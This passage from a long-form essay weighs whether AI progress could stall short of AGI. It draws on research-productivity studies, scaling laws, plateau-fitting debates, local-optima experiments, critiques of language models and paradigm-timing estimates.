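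Defenders of the argument often reply that slow progress only delays AGI. This is true if the yearly gains never fall below some fixed size. If each year's gain is 20 divided by the number of the year, the machine will eventually reach any required score, but it can take a very long time. Had AGI required a score of 200, the machine would have reached it in year 1,674. If each gain is half the last, the machine may never reach the required score.

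### Research that takes more and more effort

Technologies do sometimes stop improving. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the airspeed record as an example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Engineers improved each type of engine until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better type. The last type reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Progress then stopped without a catastrophe, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor rather than because engineers were unable to build one.

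Computer chips have a very different history. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's Law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined how much research this took. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. By this measure, research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the spending give different results, such as an 8-fold fall by the most conservative measure and a 352-fold fall if only Intel and AMD are included.

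Research on crop yields also became about 5% less productive each year. New areas of research might have made up for declining productivity in old ones, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole American economy. They found that research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

One objection is that these figures count every doubling as the same amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings make a chip more than 30 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that doubling the density of such a chip takes more people than doubling that of the original. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead, and finds that American firms get more of them per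 unit of research than they used to, while the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined.

These results are compatible, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement in productivity, while Fort and colleagues count inventions. Improvement is the better measure for AGI, since a laboratory could patent a thousand minor inventions without getting much closer to it. Chips became millions of times denser even as research productivity fell, so falling productivity doesn't imply a ceiling. But it does mean that steady improvement can depend on ever-growing effort, and may level off if the effort stops growing.

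The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, suggests that research gets harder partly because researchers must learn more before they can contribute as knowledge accumulates. He matched American patents to the ages of about 55,000 inventors and found that the average age at first invention was rising by 0.66 years a decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields.

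Discovery would stop if training took a whole lifetime. But if training lengthens by 0.66 years a decade, inventors lose less than seven years of working life per century, and they can narrow their fields and work in larger teams. New knowledge can also reduce how much people have to learn. Astronomers no longer have to learn the elaborate system of circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' positions, because a few laws of motion predict them better. The burden of knowledge therefore seems to slow discovery without stopping it.

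### Fewer people and forgotten skills

A soft limit can become a ceiling if the number of researchers shrinks. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, modelled this. In a simple version of his model, the growth rate of knowledge A depends on the population N:

growth rate of A = α × N × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the population stays the same, knowledge after t years is

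A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate today. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3. If g is 1%, knowledge reaches 1.6 times its present level after a century and 3.1 times after a thousand years. It grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling, like the score that passes 100 in year 11.

If the population instead shrinks by a fraction η every year, knowledge can never exceed

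A(0) × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

With g and η both at 1%, this is about 1.6 times the present level, and other plausible values give about 1.9. The increase is limited because a population shrinking by 1% a year will do only as much research in all its remaining time as a population of today's size would do in a hundred years.

A shrinking population could put a permanent ceiling on knowledge without any catastrophe, and this is a realistic possibility. Jones cites United Nations figures showing that women were having an average of 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. But a shrinking population would take generations to have much effect, and AI is changing from year to year. AI systems may also add to the research workforce. Even if there is a ceiling, the knowledge needed for AGI may lie below it.

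Jones's model assumes that people never forget anything. If they do, progress can stall even with a constant number of researchers. Suppose a society gains 10 units of knowledge a year and loses 5% of what it has. At 200 units, it would lose 10 a year, as much as it gains, so its knowledge would stop growing.

Societies have lost important skills. Greeks lost the ability to write when the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC and did not regain it for roughly four centuries. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

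Neglect can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In the 2000s, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons discovered that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material it had produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers needed years to recover the process, partly because it had depended on an impurity that nobody knew was important. People who build something without understanding how it works are especially vulnerable to this kind of loss, because their records can leave out details that matter.

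Much of modern AI is built that way, but its programs, papers and trained networks are easy to copy. The skills needed to make advanced chips are easier to lose, because only a few companies have them. Losing them would be a severe setback, but engineers could probably recover them, as they recovered Fogbank, unless the industry and institutions that support such work had also collapsed.

### Scaling laws

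AI has diminishing returns of its own, and researchers have measured them closely. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and arrived at

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of word fragments in the training text, and L is the average loss. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives

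1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Making both the model and its training text ten times larger would take about 100 times as much computation. The last two terms would fall from a total of about 0.25 to about 0.12, but the irreducible term would stay at 1.69. This is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because part of any text is unpredictable. Someone who writes "my sister's name is" could continue with any of hundreds of names, and no reader, however intelligent, could predict which.

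Like the score that never passes 80, prediction error therefore improves with every increase in scale but can't get past a fixed limit. Chinchilla was already close to that limit, so language models might seem to have little left to gain.

That would be a mistake, because a tiny reduction in average error can reflect a large gain in ability. Suppose that one fragment in a thousand depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and that a better model gives the right fragment a probability of 99% instead of 1%. Its average loss falls by only

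ln(0.99/0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.005

which would hardly show on a graph. Yet the model has gone from almost always failing at that reasoning to almost always succeeding.

People are also far from the floor. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans were worse at predicting the next fragment than even fairly small language models. A machine at the floor would be far better than any person at this task, so the floor doesn't imply that machines must stay below human ability. The floor's value is also uncertain, since researchers at Epoch AI fitted the same kind of formula to Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got 1.82 instead of 1.69. And the formula covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

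Scaling laws don't show that AGI will arrive. They predict a model's loss, and nobody has a reliable formula for working out from the loss what the model can do.

Developers have kept reducing the error through the fivefold yearly growth in computation that Epoch AI reports. In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. If it has continued, the two trends together are worth

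5 × 2.8 = 14

times as much computation every year. At that rate, developers get the hundredfold increase that halves the avoidable error in less than two years.

The cost of training is growing 3.5-fold a year, which can't last. If it levelled off and nothing else changed, cheaper hardware would still multiply computation by about 5/3.5, or 1.4, each year. Combined with better algorithms, this would be equivalent to about four times as much computation each year, and the same halving would take a little over three years. This may be too optimistic, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running ever larger experiments. Still, the end of the spending boom would probably slow progress well before stopping it.

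### Recognizing a plateau

Sceptics often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Alexander accepts this but denies that anyone can tell from it when growth will level off. He describes how forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to flatten, and were wrong year after year.

His main example is about AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the results of 15 leading models and concluded that the curve had passed its steepest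 point in June 2025.

The sigmoid matched the existing results more closely than METR's exponential did. But Ge and colleagues had chosen it to minimize the same error they used to compare the two curves, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. New results soon counted against the sigmoid. FAI's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the day Ge and colleagues' paper came out, and that both followed the exponential trend.

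Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the data also fitted a plateau, which was a reasonable point. They also proposed a more detailed model, which multiplies a language model's underlying ability by its skill at step-by-step reasoning, with each following a sigmoid. Its projections stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, so up to then the two curves were as hard to tell apart as the first three years of scores in the table.

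Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several sigmoids with staggered starts can grow roughly exponentially for a long time, then flatten after the last one passes its steepest point. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, similarly describes AI progress as a relay race of S-curves. He notes that headlines announced a wall in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2024 headlines roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason at length, which began another steep climb.

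So Lovely largely agrees with Ge and colleagues about how progress works. None of them can know how many more S-curves there will be, because that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Moore's Law moved from one S-curve to the next many times, but Lovely notes that its doubling time has now slowed to about three years. He doesn't think AI can improve this way forever either.

For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law: expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the current period of AI progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026. On his assumptions, the probability that it lasts at least t more years is

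7 / (7 + t)

The probability that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. Alexander argues that anyone who expects it to end sooner should either give a better model or explain why this rule doesn't apply.

That is a reasonable challenge to people who think progress is about to slow. But the same formula gives the trend a 50% chance of ending within seven years and only a 9% chance of lasting another seventy, so it doesn't support the idea that progress will continue for as long as AGI requires. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a reply to Alexander, Runchey asks modellers to state in advance what would prove their models wrong, which is a fair demand to make of both optimists and sceptics.

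The case for AGI is stronger if it rests on how little improvement is still needed rather than on how long improvement can last. If the machine whose gains halve every year had started at 65 instead of 40, it would have reached 100 in three years. GPT-4 scored 27% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 57% two years later, and newer models have advanced a good deal further. Each advance reduces how much more progress we have to assume, provided that the same kind of work can produce the remaining abilities.

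## Local peaks and dead ends

The abilities AI still lacks may differ in kind from those researchers already know how to produce, in which case AI is further from AGI than some people hope. Researchers could get stuck at a design that no small change improves, or spend decades improving systems in a direction that doesn't lead to AGI.

### Getting stuck

Hill climbing is a simple way to search for a better design. The searcher makes a small change, keeps it if it helps, and repeats, like a walker in thick fog who finds high ground by feeling which way the slope rises. Suppose there are ten possible designs in a row, and each change moves the search one place along the row.

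| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A hill climber who starts at design 1 moves to 2, 3 and then 4, and stops at this local peak because both neighbours are worse. Design 10 is much better, but to reach it the climber would have to pass through designs 5 and 6, and a hill climber never moves to a worse design. If the climber always picks the better neighbour, six of the ten starting points lead to design 4 and the other four lead to design 10.

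A climber who could move four places at once could jump from design 4 to design 8, and then go on to design 10. Whether a design is a local peak therefore depends partly on how much people can change at a time. But there are far more large changes to try than small ones. If a machine has 100 parts and each has one alternative, an engineer can swap a single part in 100 ways and four parts in about 3.9 million ways.

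### The first-step fallacy

Researchers can also make steady progress on an approach that will never produce general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of inferring from early success that the same approach will reach the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared early claims about AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

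The climber at design 4 runs out of improvements, and anyone can see that progress has stopped. The monkey could find a taller tree every year and report steady progress while improving the wrong thing. Rising scores are therefore good evidence that AI hasn't reached a local peak, but much weaker evidence that it is on the right path.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2022) lists this fallacy first among four that lead people to underestimate how hard AI is. She quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who believe they are "inching along a continuum" towards AI, and collects some of their forecasts. In 2015, for example, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook aimed to beat human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. But she also includes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the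 mid-2020s. His prediction looked rash for a long time, but looks much less so at the end of 2026.

Sceptics can overreach, as Bar-Hillel himself did in 1960 when he argued that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means an enclosure for children in the sentence "The box was in the pen." He was right that the dictionaries and grammar rules of the time couldn't do it, but language models now handle such sentences easily. Pointing out the first-step fallacy removes one reason to believe that an approach will succeed, but it doesn't show that the approach will fail.

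### Robots in a maze

A misleading measure of progress can lead a search into a local peak. Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program bred new networks from the ones that scored best.

In one version of the experiment, robots scored more for finishing closer to the goal. The harder of two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal without reaching it, so a robot had to move away from the goal, and lose points, to find the way round. In the other version, called novelty search, the program ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing in places where few had finished before. The novelty of a finishing point x was its average distance from the k nearest finishing points of other robots,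 past and present:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

A robot that joined a crowd in a dead end scored badly, however close it was to the goal.

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in only 3, no better than choosing the parents at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search and rewarding closeness both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search took about 18,000 attempts on average and rewarding closeness about 56,000. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes tests in still harder mazes. In the hardest, rewarding closeness failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48.

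Rewarding novelty doesn't always help. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the maze, robots could finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 solved by rewarding closeness to the goal. The search for AGI seems more like this open maze than the enclosed one, because endlessly many programs do something new but useless.

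In a workshop talk, Stanley described a similar result involving a website where people bred pictures. Its users had arrived at a picture that looked like a skull. A program designed to evolve the same skull by keeping whatever resembled it most still had terrible results after 30,000 generations. The pictures that led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and people had chosen them because they were interesting for other reasons. AI has also depended on such a stepping stone. Companies developed graphics chips to draw video games, and those chips later made it affordable to train large neural networks. Anyone who funded inventions in the 1990s based on their resemblance to AGI would probably have passed over graphics chips.

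### Groups that copy too well

People can make the same mistake by copying whoever is ahead. Maxime Derex, who ran the wheel experiment, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd studied this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). They had 144 students play a game in groups of six. Over 72 turns, each student tried to develop a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. A player could advance three levels on either path alone, but reaching the fourth required the third-level ingredients from both.

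In 12 of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each turn. Each of the other 12 groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's results. After that, players occasionally visited another pair.

None of the fully connected groups discovered both third-level ingredients. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven went on to the fourth level. The fully connected groups did better at first, but their players adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns in almost 70% of cases, which soon put everyone on the same path. These fully connected groups found their best remedies after 35 turns on average, less than halfway through the game. Five of the partly connected groups also failed, and in three of those, all three pairs happened to take the same path.

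Derex and Boyd had designed the game so that progress would require combining two paths. They acknowledge that connected groups did better in an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. In that experiment players could move to any point on a map at any time, so a group stuck on a low peak could leave it in one jump. Isolation also has drawbacks outside the laboratory, because small groups invent less and lose skills more easily. Derex, Perreault and Boyd conclude in *Divide and conquer* (2018) that an intermediate amount of separation works best. Copying therefore harms a field more when its next advance needs ideas from paths it has stopped exploring.

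### Why traps may be rarer than they look

A row of ten designs exaggerates the danger of getting stuck, because there are only two ways to move. A point is a true local peak only if every direction leads down. Suppose that, at a spot where the ground is level, each of d directions independently has an even chance of curving down. The probability that all of them do is

(1/2)^d

which is 1/4 for two directions and about 10^−30 for a hundred. At most level spots some direction still leads up, as on a mountain pass. Large neural networks have billions of weights, and each is a direction in which training can move.

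This is only an illustration, because the directions aren't really independent, but experiments point to the same conclusion. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues presented evidence that such passes hinder training more than true traps do. In 2018 two teams found paths between separately trained networks along which the error stayed low.

This is a good reason to think training rarely gets trapped, but it is less reassuring about the search for better designs. A training program calculates the slope in every direction at once, while researchers have to test each change with an experiment. If only one change in a billion leads out of a dead end, researchers who can try a thousand are unlikely to find it. Extra dimensions also don't help if the program is minimizing the wrong error.

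Another reason for optimism is that a research field isn't a single climber. In the row of ten designs, a climber with a random starting point has a 40% chance of reaching the best one. With ten climbers who start independently, the chance that at least one gets there is

1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 99.4%

That advantage disappears if they all follow the leader, and there is some evidence that AI researchers do. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes research by Beichen Lu and colleagues on computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. Their work suggests that major AI breakthroughs draw so much attention to the winning approach that the diversity of ideas shrinks. Popular AI cautions that this is still a hypothesis about how science works and is not evidence that current methods have reached a technical ceiling.

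François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October. Chollet blamed the company for leading other laboratories to stop publishing their research, and for drawing attention and money away from everything except language models. Even on his account, though, the effect is a delay of some years.

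### How AI changed paths before

AI has already left one path that most of its researchers followed for decades, which was to work with symbols and rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools. In the first, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had concluded by 1955 that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything in the world, and that programs could serve as rules for relating them. The second tried to imitate networks of neurons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest of these networks couldn't learn some very basic patterns, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. By then, most researchers belonged to the first school.

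Symbolic AI had successes, including programs that proved theorems and "expert systems" that advised companies in the 1980s. But every exception required another rule, and the programs failed badly outside their narrow subjects. The market for expert systems collapsed at the end of the decade. Meanwhile, a minority of researchers had kept working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a way to train networks with several layers, which can learn patterns that the simplest networks could not. After a neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012, most AI researchers switched to neural networks.

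This history supports Dreyfus in one respect, since decades of real progress with rules didn't lead where researchers had expected. It also shows that a field can recover from such a mistake, at least if somebody has kept working on another approach. Many researchers had thought neural networks were a dead end too, which is a reason to be careful about declaring one.

### The dispute over language models

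Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computer science for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of large language models. He said at Davos in January 2026 that they will never achieve humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed (Fortune, 2026). He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn, largely from video, to predict how a situation will develop.

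One of LeCun's arguments is about accumulating errors. A language model writes one word fragment at a time. If each fragment has an independent probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n fragments stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1% and n at 1,000, this is about 0.004%. The weak point is the assumption that errors are irretrievable. Models trained to reason at length often detect a mistake and go back, and can use other programs to check their work. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean checker had to accept every line, so errors couldn't build up unnoticed.

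LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10^15 bytes

That was about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children who are born blind still grow up intelligent. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that people often cite the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best route to machine intelligence. The column is sceptical, but concedes that language models have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected." Keller's life shows that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but she could still touch, smell and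 move, so it doesn't show that text alone is enough.

Richard Sutton argued in his 2025 interview that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal by which to judge whether it did the right thing. He wants machines that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. Developers have partly met his objection with reinforcement learning, which gives a model a goal, such as solving a problem correctly. But most models' weights stay fixed once training ends, so although these models can keep notes and consult them later, they don't become more skilled through practice.

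Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic programs to reason reliably. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, he said at a summit in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI won't arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. His prediction about 2027 is a much weaker claim than saying that language models can never lead to AGI.

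The main evidence that the models are not a dead end is what they have done since critics first called them one. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November 2026. As well as the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems helped to prove that major classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty, and to settle a series of conjectures in combinatorics. A 16-year-old produced some of the combinatorics results by running AI tools from a laptop. VentureBeat adds that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, so Sutton's point about goals may still hold.

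The two sides disagree less than the phrase "dead end" suggests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that current systems are "nowhere near" AGI, but *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that getting there may take only "one or two big innovations". In the same collection, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that making models a hundred times bigger would transform everything. Today's systems already combine a language model with reinforcement learning, image processing and outside programs. Lean is a symbolic program, so the Riemann proof came from something like the partnership Marcus recommends. If somebody builds AGI by adding a new kind of memory to a language model, both sides could claim to be right, LeCun because language models weren't enough and his opponents because they were most of what was needed.

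### What researchers think

Critics of language models often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025; TechSpot). TechSpot also reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the study, considered the vast investment in scaling misplaced.

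The 76% figure is less decisive than it sounds. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded to the survey, of whom about 20% were students and only 19% worked mainly in corporate research, where companies build the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from a smaller group. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The survey came before most of the mathematical results of 2026, so it would be worth repeating.

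The question was also about scaling alone, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years because they think somebody will have a new idea by then.

A newer assessment comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarizes its November 2026 edition. The 12 panellists think that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the leading models costs too much. They expect future advances to come from better algorithms, more compact models and letting models reason for longer. This forecast doesn't imply that progress will end or that the new methods will reach AGI.

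### Waiting for a new paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument the critics' premise that AGI needs a new paradigm, or basic approach. He then asks how long people will take to find one. The past landmarks he lists include neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017.

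Alexander again uses Lindy's Law, which has a simple justification. Suppose that t years have passed since the last paradigm, and that today falls at a random point in the gap before the next one. If a fraction f of the gap has passed, the whole gap lasts t/f years. The remaining wait is longer than x years if t/f is greater than t + x, which means that f is less than t/(t + x). Since f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,

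P(wait > x) = t/(t + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance that something as important arrives within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Deep learning was 16 years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally big advance within about five years. Alexander points out that people who think language models will suffice expect AGI about that soon.

Alexander also thinks a new paradigm would catch up quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale it up, but they now have enormous data centres ready. If language models stopped improving, the laboratories would try the alternatives they already knew about. New paradigms may get harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers to compensate. Their numbers will help less if most of them work on the same approach, as the study of 7.2 million papers suggests.

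Alexander's formula is hard to refute with historical evidence. During the 43-year gap from 1967 to 2010, someone who applied it every year would have expected too short a wait in the first half and too long a wait in the second, and the same would be true of a gap of any length. In 1976, when networks with several layers were nine years old, the formula would have given a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years. The actual wait was another 34 years. The formula is a sensible way to express ignorance, but it uses no information about AI except the date of the last paradigm.

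The choice of date also matters a lot. Alexander's list ends with models that reason step by step, which date from 2024. If AGI requires only another advance of that size, t is 2 years and there is a 25% chance of one within eight months. If AGI requires something as new as neural networks were in the 1950s, t is about 70 years and there is a 25% chance of it within about 23 years. People who disagree about what is wrong with language models will therefore get very different answers from the same formula.

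A different assumption is that paradigms arrive at a constant average rate, however long it has been since the last one. The four landmarks from the 1950s to 2017 have three gaps between them, averaging about 20 years. The chance of another within three years is then

1 − e^(−3/20) ≈ 14%

which is lower than Alexander's figure but still substantial. The two assumptions differ much more about long waits. Lindy's Law gives a 9/109, or 8%, chance of waiting more than a century, while the constant rate gives e^(−5), or 0.7%. Three gaps are far too few to show which is right.

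Alexander's calculation also assumes that the next paradigm will be the one AGI needs. If only one new paradigm in three would lead there, the 25% falls to about 8%. Both methods also assume that people can find the right paradigm eventually. A 10% chance that they never could would reduce Alexander's 25% only to 22.5%. The possibility of permanent failure therefore barely changes forecasts for the next few years, and even a good record of such forecasts would be little evidence of how likely permanent failure is.

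## Whether general intelligence requires a sudden jump

Even with the right paradigm, researchers might see little sign of general intelligence until one last change produced it. In a qualitative jump like this, a small improvement brings a new kind of ability. If AGI requires such a jump, rising scores on existing tests are a poor guide to how close it is.

### Three pictures of general intelligence

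General intelligence might be a continuum, with a crow having more of it than a frog and a person more than a crow. If so, every real improvement brings a machine closer to AGI, and small improvements fail to reach it only if they shrink too fast, like the yearly gains that never take a score past 80.

General intelligence might be a collection of many separate skills. If so, each improvement would add a skill or part of one, and a machine would become AGI when its collection roughly matched a person's. No single addition would be enough to turn a machine into AGI. People could still fail to build AGI, either because there are too many skills to find or because a few are very hard to produce.

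Or there might be a capability threshold. A nuclear chain reaction shows how smooth change can produce one. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes r further splits on average, and r is below 1, a single split leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each atom that splits in a nuclear chain reaction causes an average of r more to split, one initial split leads to a total of 2 splits when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once r passes 1, the reaction keeps growing until the fuel runs out or blows itself apart. Engineers can raise r in small, equal steps, including the one that takes it past 1. An observer could tell how close the threshold was by measuring r, but not by listening for explosions, because there would be none before r passed 1.

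These views can overlap. A machine might need many skills, one of which is the ability to learn the rest. Adding that skill would then matter far more than adding any other.

### Number systems and computers

David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes the "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything of a certain kind.

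One of his examples is writing numbers. With tally marks, a shepherd needs a hundred strokes for a hundred sheep. Roman numerals are much shorter, but their largest ordinary symbol is M, for a thousand, so a million takes a thousand Ms unless somebody invents another symbol. In the system that Indian mathematicians developed, the value of a digit depends on its position:

507 = 5 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 1

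Each extra position allows numbers ten times larger, so ten symbols are enough for every whole number. This small change in the rules removes the limit on how large a number can be written.

People can come very close to a jump like this without making it. In the third century BC Archimedes devised a way to name numbers up to a 1 followed by 80,000 million million zeros. He stopped there, although he could have extended the same method forever. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, that could have carried out any computation given enough time and memory. He never finished building it, and universal computers arrived only about a century later. The British Colossus machines of the Second World War had most of the technology needed for a universal computer but were used only to break codes.

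On the other hand, the people who made these jumps were often trying to do something more modest. American engineers built ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, but it soon proved useful for forecasting the weather and designing the hydrogen bomb. This suggests that AGI could also arrive as a by-product of ordinary improvement.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch argues that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough because it differs in kind from every other program. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that giving AI more and more predetermined functions won't make it general. He uses chess as an example. Since Alan Turing designed a chess program in 1948, he says, programmers have made every improvement by narrowing the search to moves that are likely to win. An AGI could decide to play an interesting move instead of a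 winning one, or invent another game. Deutsch concludes that researchers will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective, because a thinking machine must be free to change its objectives.

This describes chess programs better than language models, which developers have improved largely by training them on a wider range of material. Predicting the next word is a fixed and testable objective, yet models that began with it can propose explanations and criticize them. Deutsch could reply that they do so only when somebody asks. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations." But most people are paid to work on problems someone else chose. A machine that never chose its own problems might still do nearly all of that work, though it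 would be bad at directing research.

### Apes and people

The best-known argument for a threshold compares people with chimpanzees. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, but only humans have science and industry. Yudkowsky thought this "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, where adding one last component makes a machine far more powerful.

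In the 2012 essay, Deutsch is encouraged by the same comparison. People can create explanations and apes can't, so he argues that the information that makes the difference must lie in the relatively few places where human and ape DNA differ. He thinks a single idea may be all that separates us from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had.

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at only about 35 million single letters. At two bits a letter, that is less than 9 megabytes, most of which probably has no effect on the brain. But this measures only what evolution had to add to an ape. A ten-line correction can make a useless program useful, but only for someone who has the rest of the program, and nobody has a program that does what an ape's brain does.

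Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the sudden success of humans does not show that general intelligence requires crossing a threshold. Evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it is no surprise that simple changes could make them much better at it. If evolution had been selecting apes for that ability all along, human success would suggest that a little more brain can bring a huge increase in power. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, so they should see the benefits earlier and more gradually.

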